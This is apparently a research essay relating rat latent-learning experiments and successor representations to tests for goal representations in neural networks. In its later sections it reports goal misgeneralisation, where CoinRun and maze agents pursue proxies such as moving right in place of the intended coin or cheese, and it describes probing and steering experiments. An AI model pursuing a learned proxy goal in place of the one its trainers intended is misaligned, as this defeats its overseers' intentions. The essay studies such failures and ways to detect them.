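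In Guthrie's theory, learning requires no reward. The mazes had one-way doors, so rats could not turn back. Whatever mistakes a rat made at a junction, its last response there was to take the correct alley, and by Guthrie's principle it should repeat that response. But then the rats should have stopped making errors before they found any food.

In another version of the experiment, rats find a reward that they don't want at the time. In 1946 Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water on one side and food on the other. When they later made the rats hungry instead, the rats still went to the side where the water had been. Rats with a map, or with a separate cached value for each reward, should have gone to the food. Experiments succeeded more often when the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty while they explored. Tolman blamed such failures on strong motivation,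 which he thought made maps narrower. This is plausible, but it again lets the theory fit either result.

Even the original effect did not always appear. Meehl and MacCorquodale, who did not object to Tolman's theory in principle, reported in 1951 that they had failed to find it.

Textbooks often leave out this history. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and objected to the repeated claims that the experiments proved reward unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories could not explain them. The objection is fair, since Spence's theory can explain the basic result, though the theory has more difficulty explaining why some kinds of exploration help more than others.

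### How the animal explored

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe an earlier experiment that compared kinds of exploration. One group of rats explored a maze for five days in trials that ended where food would later be, which Menezes and colleagues call *targeted* pre-exposure. A second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters took these rats out wherever they were (*continuous* pre-exposure). Two other groups only got used to confinement, and a fifth had no pre-exposure. After food was added, the targeted group learned fastest, and the continuous group learned faster than the rats that had not explored.

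The continuous group's advantage over the confined rats suggests that exploration does more than make rats calmer. The reward of leaving the maze doesn't easily explain this advantage either, since these rats left from all over the maze. The targeted group's additional advantage is weaker evidence for a map, because if leaving the maze is a reward, those rats had five days of rewarded practice at reaching the goal.

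Sutherland and Linggard found a similar difference in rats searching for a hidden platform in a pool. One group had previously sat on the platform where it would later be hidden, a second had sat on a platform in the wrong position (*mistargeted* pre-exposure), and a third had seen only a different pool in another room. The first group did much better than the other two. The mistargeted rats were slower than the third group at first but overtook it once they had found the right place. Their slow start fits a learned tendency to go to the wrong place. Their later advantage suggests that they had also learned something about the room that they could use for a new goal.

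Simulations can show what kind of stored knowledge would produce such results. In an early example, *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*, Sutton and Pinette (1985) let a network wander through a small maze without reward. The predictions it learned were in effect a successor representation. When they then introduced a reward, the system solved the maze much faster than it did without exploration. They pointed out that the kind of connections that held these predictions can also store stimulus-response links.

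Menezes and colleagues used a modern version, the *deep SR*, in which neural networks learn the predictions. They gave their agent 50 trials without reward and then 50 with a reward at the goal, in an open grid of 100 squares and in a maze with 14 junctions like Tolman's. Each kind of pre-exposure they tried helped the agent overall, and targeted pre-exposure helped most. In one version of the grid, the mistargeted agent did worst on the earliest rewarded trials and then improved, much like the rats in the pool.

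The differences arise because a successor representation (SR) depends on how the agent behaved while learning it. After trials that ended at the goal, the agent's SR predicted the goal even from distant squares, so a reward at the goal raised the value of the right moves along much of the route. After continuous exploration, the reward had less effect on the value of moves far from the goal.

One-way doors had a similar effect. Daub had found that exploring the maze first helped rats when it had no doors. When there were doors during learning, rats new to the maze did almost as well as rats that had explored it. In the simulations, doors helped agents whether or not they had explored first. A deep SR agent that had explored with doors could also solve the maze within 500 steps after the doors were removed, but agents that had never had doors could not. This result resembles Guthrie's account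 in one respect, because the doors changed what the agent learned by controlling which way it left each junction.

These simulations show that an SR is enough to reproduce the main results, but they are weaker evidence that rats have one. In the targeted and mistargeted trials, Menezes and colleagues made the agent replay an extra step from the final square to itself, to imitate the time rats spend in a goal box. Without that step, the agent never mastered the task.

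Their comparison agent, Dyna-DQN, also makes the SR look more distinctive than it is. It did equally well after every kind of pre-exposure, and they describe it as model-based. But by their own account it did not build a model of the maze while exploring, so its results don't show how a planner would perform. A planner with a complete map should benefit equally from any exploration that covered the whole maze, and the rats behaved less like this than like the deep SR agent. However, a rat planning with an incomplete map would also know most about the places where it had spent the most time.

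### Trained networks and unused knowledge

Trained AI systems often do worse than the rats. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks learn what their current task requires, but often can't use other information from the same training data to do a different task. To test this, they trained transformers from scratch, controlling exactly what the networks saw.

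One test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into others. The network was trained on complete definitions of the codebooks and many messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. After training, the network could recite the definition, and it could encode the missing symbols if the definition was in its *context*, the text given to it as input. Without the definition in context, its accuracy on messages made of those symbols was close to zero.

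A second test used facts of the form "Plato taught Aristotle". The network learned 20,000 facts about made-up entities and all but 200 of their reversals. It could recall the forward versions of those 200 and could reverse a fact given in its context. But its accuracy was again close to zero when it had to produce the missing reversals from memory.

The test closest to Tolman's used mazes with 20 objects. During training, agents had to go to 15 of the objects in each maze and passed the other five many times. When Lampinen and colleagues later sent them to one of those five, they did much worse than with the practised targets. This happened with agents that learned by reinforcement and with agents that learned by copying the best routes. The reinforcement learners also had to reconstruct everything they saw, so they had not ignored the five objects.

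Lampinen and colleagues then gave the networks an episodic memory. Before each task, they put at least one relevant training episode into the network's context, along with some irrelevant ones in most tests. The networks did very well on the missing symbols and reversals. In the mazes, the agents improved significantly but still did much worse on the five objects than on the practised ones. Irrelevant episodes alone gave no substantial benefit.

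The networks also had to learn how to use a recalled episode. Normally the training data included documents in which one part helped to complete another, such as a fact followed by its reversal. When Lampinen and colleagues left these documents out, the networks with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals and 6% of the missing symbols right.

Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant episodes themselves, so these results show how much a good memory could help but not how to build one. The network without retrieval also did fairly well on reversals in another set of facts, where similar things tended to have similar properties. It could often guess an answer from what it knew about similar things, which an S-R theorist would call stimulus generalisation.

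The network without retrieval is much like the rat of S-R theory, since it can use what it has learned only when it gets a familiar kind of cue. With retrieval, the same kind of network can work out a new answer from an old experience when it needs one, as Fang and Rajan's transformer did with its record of exploration. The recalled episode is a memory of where things are in the maze, which the agent stored before it had any use for it. This is the kind of knowledge Tolman thought his rats had, even if an S-R theorist can call the episode a stimulus and the next move a response to it.

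## When a predictive feature counts as a goal representation

An agent can know where things are without wanting to reach any of them. A rat that knows where the food and water are may be heading for either, or for neither if it has just eaten and drunk. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) distinguishes belief-like states, which represent what is probable, from desire-like states, which represent what is valuable. Some accounts of neural networks concern only belief-like states. For example, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) holds that a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models and supports reliable predictions. A network could meet these conditions without having a goal.

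A goal representation is an internal state that specifies an outcome and directs behaviour towards it. A cached value or a row of a successor representation (SR) therefore has to do more than predict to count as one. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what else it must do.

### Beliefs, desires and states that do both jobs

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is goal-directed only if experiments show that it rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire, and experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action causes. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always preceded food. When experimenters began withholding the food whenever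 the pigeon pecked, the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again because the pigeon was no longer pecking, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Getting food without pecking made the pigeon start pecking again. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, this should have weakened the belief. The pigeon evidently predicted food, but the prediction triggered pecking regardless of the pecking's effect. Hull's anticipatory goal response, r_G, could produce the same cycle, since it also prompts movement directly.

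A failed test may also mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson point out that switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how they work for sugar solution, but only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. An experimenter who hadn't given them that experience might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution.

Heyes and Dickinson do not accept a cognitive map as sufficient evidence of beliefs. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so their behaviour there will look rational whatever causes it. Only unusual situations can show whether an animal acts on what its map represents. Training fits a network to its training situations in much the same way, so its behaviour in them will look purposeful.

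*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, treats these conditions as assuming more theory than a definition of goals needs. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* instead makes the desire condition more explicit by requiring the agent to select its actions using internally generated representations of the outcomes it wants.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan accepts much simpler states. Her paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) begins with a grocery list, which can either describe what is in a bag or direct someone to buy things. If the list and the bag's contents differ, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory, and in the bag when it is a shopping list. Philosophers disagree about whether an inner model differs from other representations in its format or in its content, but the grocery list's format does not show whether it is an inventory or a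 shopping list.

Millikan argues that some states, which she calls *pushmi-pullyu representations* after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, both describe the world and direct action. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come. It triggers their approach directly, without their having to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. A bee may also have such a representation if another bee's dance leads it to mark the position of nectar on an inner map and it uses the mark only to fly there. Purely directive states require more of an animal, because it can use them only by combining them with facts about how to get what they specify.

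On Millikan's theory, the function of a directive state is to bring about the outcome it specifies. A state has that function if producing such outcomes explains why states of its kind, or the mechanisms that make them, have persisted. It can have the function even if it rarely succeeds, just as eyeblinks serve to keep things out of the eye though most of them keep nothing out. In a trained network, the counterpart of this function would be whatever effect led training to strengthen the feature.

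Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's theory of content makes every representation both descriptive and directive. If so, the theory can't separate a goal from a mere prediction. A possible reply is that the idea of a representation that is both does not depend on her theory. The idea helps explain how a chick that hears a hen's food call can adjust its behaviour to the position of the food without inference, whatever gives the call its meaning.

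Showing that a system is an agent does not show that it represents a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which teaches a system the right output for each input, are not. Butlin's reason is that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. By this standard, a system with only cached values is an agent, even though nothing inside it specifies an outcome.

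The most exact criteria for networks concern descriptions of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads certain facts about the world from the network's activations. The facts must themselves be simple enough for a person to understand. The network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function could read the same facts from its raw input. If one could, finding the facts inside the network would reveal little about what it computes. The paper adds that perfect performance is not evidence of a world model, since a lookup table could achieve it. Its criteria cover only the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work. They do not address goals, so a feature could meet all of them without influencing where an agent goes.

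### Four tests

These proposals, together with the problems that r_G and the SR ran into, suggest four tests for a goal representation:

1. *Specificity*: the feature specifies one outcome among others that the agent could pursue.
2. *Separability*: the feature can change without the agent relearning its predictions.
3. *Redirection*: changing the feature makes the agent pursue the new outcome by suitable means.
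4. *Transfer*: the feature still works under policies other than the one that formed it.

The table applies them to five features from earlier sections. M is the SR's table of predicted visits, and w is the list of weights giving each predicted feature's worth.

| Feature | Specificity | Separability | Redirection | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | No | No | One choice at a time | No |
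| Latent state in the two-step task | Yes | Yes | While actions lead where they usually do | In part |
| Row of M | No | No | No | No |
| Weight vector w | If one weight dominates | Yes | Where the predictions reach | Yes for w, no for the predictions |
| Decoded Sokoban plan | As the end of a route | Yes | To new routes; new outcomes untested | Untested |

A cached value fails the specificity criterion because 8.1 could stand for any outcome of that worth. Changing a cached value is also a poor way to redirect behaviour. Suppose the right-hand corridor of the small maze forks, with water one way and an empty box the other. If an experimenter raises the stored value of going right from 0.81 to 9, the agent will turn right at the start, but at the fork it will use its old values and go to the water. To send it to the empty box, the experimenter would have to change the stored values at every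 choice on the way. Keeping a separate value for each kind of reward helps with specificity, since the agent can then choose between food and water according to its needs, but each value still depends on the old policy.

The latent state in the two-step task does better. It represents which of two places, a or b, is currently good, and the agent can revise it after a few trials. If an experimenter changed it from a to b, the agent would choose action B, which usually leads to b. But the agent would still choose B if the transitions had reversed, because it has no record of where actions lead. MuZero's latent states may not even be specific, since one of them can represent two outcomes of equal value.

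Swapping rows of M shows most clearly how a prediction differs from a goal. Suppose an experimenter swaps the agent's rows for going left and going right, while the food stays on the left and its recorded worth stays at 10. The agent now values going left at 0.81 and going right at 8.1, so it goes right and arrives at the water. It is still pursuing food, but it is wrong about which action leads there. An experimenter who recorded only the turn might conclude that the swap had changed the agent's goal, but could check by showing the agent the real layout again. An agent with a false belief would then return to the food, while one with a new goal would use the correction to reach the water.

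The vector w comes closest to passing all four tests. Changing it immediately redirects the agent to whichever action its predictions favour, though those predictions cover only the agent's usual behaviour, which is the main limit of w. It is also not entirely clear which of Millikan's lists w resembles. It resembles a shopping list if the agent sets it by how much it needs food and water, but is closer to an inventory of how rewarding each outcome is if the agent fills it in from rewards it has received. Either way, w has the same effect on the agent's next choice. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether the descriptive and prescriptive parts of a world model have to be separate components, and explore the possibility that both emerge together from an agent's goal.

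The plans decoded from the Sokoban networks change within a few steps of computation, without retraining. However, the interventions made the agent take a longer route to the same result, so they changed its means but not its end. Millikan suggests that human intentions both direct action and describe the future, which lets people plan around what they already intend to do. The decoded arrows direct action, and they also describe the future in this sense if the network uses one box's route when planning another's.

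The verdicts also depend on whose conditions one accepts. For Heyes and Dickinson, neither w nor M would be enough alone, but an agent that combined them would have something like a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The latent-state agent would fail their conditions because it has no belief about what its actions cause. Millikan could count its latent state as a pushmi-pullyu representation, and perhaps a cached value too, since a cached value both describes how much reward lies ahead and draws the agent towards it. But a cached value would direct the agent to get reward, not to reach the food. A theorist who wants "goal" to mean a particular outcome therefore has reason to require specificity, whichever account is right about the other conditions.

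### Agents that learned a different goal

The difference between predicting reward and aiming at an outcome matters in practice because an agent can learn to aim at something its trainers never rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

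In training, "get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "move right" all produced the same behaviour, just as seeking food and seeking the left-hand box do in the small maze. To distinguish "go to the end wall" from "move right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, so "move right" fits its behaviour best.

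In this actor-critic agent, however, the critic gave the highest cached values to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these values. The actor, which chooses the moves, then took the agent away from the position with the highest value. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from its cached values would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

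Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to decide whether a misbehaving agent is pursuing another goal or has simply lost its abilities. They compare two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of states and actions. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

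Here η is the prior plausibility of each reward R or rule d. If the system earns little reward in the new situation but p_agent is higher than p_device on average, it has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to being an agent for a system that kept going to the goal's old position, but only 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. This resembles the old contrast between a rat that knows a place and a rat that knows a sequence of turns. But the method needs a list of possible goals and becomes impractical in complex environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. It also infers the goal from behaviour, so it does not show that anything inside the system represents that goal.

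Millikan's theory could give a different answer about CoinRun. Moving right persisted in training because it led to the coin, the only source of reward. One could argue that a feature behind this behaviour has the function of getting the coin and fails to perform it when the coin is moved. On the behavioural definition, the agent succeeds at a different goal. Anyone predicting what the agent will do next needs the behavioural answer.

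Researchers have tested several remedies for this problem, none of which requires finding a goal inside the agent. One is varied training, which reduces the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also get coins placed anywhere else. Other studies try to help agents trained without such variety. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, hardly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and that the difference may come only from avoiding hazards. A second agent, which kept learning in the test levels without receiving rewards, turned back for coins. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little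 Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two.

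Mini and colleagues could predict the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in each maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length, so nearby cheese seems to trigger pursuit much as a stimulus triggers a response. Whether such a network has goals depends on the theory. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea points out that purely behavioural accounts of AI agency require an agent's goals to be coherent, and argues that realists, who take representations to be real inner states, need not accept this. On the realist view, a network that wavers between the cheese and the corner can have a representation of each.

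Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network that track the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in these 11 the high numbers lie where the cheese is. If the channels affect behaviour by representing that location, replacing their contents with those from another maze should matter only when the cheese is in a different place there. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The first figure need not be near 100%, since the best move may be the same even when the cheese is in a new place. The second should have been close to zero, so the channels also carry other information that affects the choice.

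Mini and colleagues then raised a single number in one of the channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The network often went through the corridors to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This is better evidence that the edit redirected the network than a single different turn would be, because the network had to find a suitable route to the new place.

The control was far from complete. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the network's probability of taking each step of the direct path to a target, averaged over the path and across all targets, was 0.647 after a change to one channel and 0.695 after a change to all 11. A network that took every step with a probability of 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although some targets were much easier to reach than average. Moving the real cheese worked better than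 either intervention, so other parts of the network must track it too. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. The channels therefore pass the transfer test only in part, since they work best where their influence matches what the network learned to do in training.

It is also unclear whether the intervention changed a goal or a belief. Raising a number in a cheese channel might make the network treat another place as its target, or represent cheese that is not there. Mini and colleagues found evidence for the second reading in a related experiment. They subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference that the presence of cheese normally makes to the network's activity. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if it had not seen any. Adding the vector did not make it seek cheese more.

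Heyes and Dickinson would ask whether the network goes to the cheese because it wants cheese, and no experiment tested this by making cheese worthless to it. On Millikan's account, the question may have no answer. If the network uses the cheese's location only to go there, the channels are like the bee's mark for nectar, which both describes and directs. By Li and colleagues' criteria, the channels may not even be a learned world model, since the network's input is a colour picture of the maze and a simple function could perhaps find the cheese in it. The channels would still matter just as much to the network's behaviour. The criteria concern how much computation it takes to represent a fact, but whether something is a goal representation depends on how the network uses that fact.

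### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied behavioural tests and probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model text grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and told it to reach the goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model responds to the goal's location rather than to incidental features of the layout.

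The key also influenced the model's moves when it was useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The 75% figure is limited evidence, because only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal and some wrong moves would head towards the key by chance. A third set of grids gives clearer evidence. These had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

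An agent trained by Langosco and colleagues had a similar bias. It learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it collected all of them before opening the last chests. Repeated reward can explain that agent's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B may instead have learned the common association between keys and progress in games, which its instructions did not fully suppress. An S-R theorist would call this a response to a familiar cue, but it could also be a second, weaker goal, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

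The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe identified 39.1%. Whether the model contains a map by Li and colleagues' criteria therefore depends on which probes count as simple. The map was coarse and often left out walls, but it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

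Another set of probes was used to decode the model's plans. Before the model reasoned, the best probe predicted its next move 41.5% of the time (25% by chance) and its next five moves 7.3% of the time (0.1% by chance). After the model reasoned, accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, but longer plans became harder to decode. The model seems to represent a rough plan at first and then mainly the immediate move.

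Arghal and colleagues argue that many of the model's mistakes were reasonable given its inaccurate map. On average, 57.9% of its non-optimal moves would have been optimal in the decoded grid. This comparison is a useful way to separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of purpose, the kind of distinction Heyes and Dickinson asked for. But in a grid with few walls, about half the possible moves may lead closer to any given square, so some mistakes will look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which would be odd if the decoded map guided them.

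Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the move. Replacing the activity at the grid text in every layer is not very different from giving the model another grid to read. When they changed only a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, the moves stayed the same. So the decoded goal location passes the specificity test, at least roughly, but nobody has shown that it passes the redirection test, and it may be only a by-product.

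### Lessons from the search for r_G

The history of r_G suggests that such claims are easier to test when the proposed goal representation can be measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Experimenters could at least measure salivation without first looking at what the dog did, which is how they found that it did not always accompany lever-pressing. Probes are not always independent in this way. The plan probes for GPT-OSS-20B were trained on the moves the model went on to make, so their accuracy shows that the model's activity predicts its behaviour, but is not also evidence that a goal explains that behaviour. Mini and colleagues identified the cheese channels by comparing them with the position of the cheese, and only then tested how they affected the network's route, so the behaviour could have failed to match the feature.

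Researchers should also be able to predict a feature's effects from what it supposedly represents before they run the test. Hull chose the numbers in his calculations to fit results he already had, and researchers who interpret networks have similar freedom in choosing the layer, probe and strength of intervention. When Arghal and colleagues allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more of the model's moves than the real grid did, but a longer list of candidates would fit more moves whatever the model represented. The permeable wall test in CoinRun is a better example because "move right" and "go to the wall" implied different behaviour, so the result could have counted against either explanation.

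Deutsch's objection to Hull, that a changed reward is not the same as a missing one, also applies to interventions. If deleting a feature stops the agent from reaching the food, the agent needed that feature, but the feature might have represented the food or the route, or merely kept the network working normally. Subtracting the cheese vector, for example, had a strong effect, but adding it had none. Replacing one goal with another is more informative because the agent then has to do something specific and new.

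Changing the goal can also show whether a probe has found the model's target or just a label in the grid. GPT-OSS-20B always had to reach the square marked as the goal, so a probe that finds this square may be detecting the mark. Experimenters could leave the mark in place and tell the model to go to the key instead. If the probe still decoded the marked square while the model walked to the key, it would have found a description of the grid. If it decoded the key's location, the experimenters could transfer the activity it decoded to a run with the original instruction and a wall across the direct route to the key. If that activity represents the goal, the model should then walk round the wall to the key.
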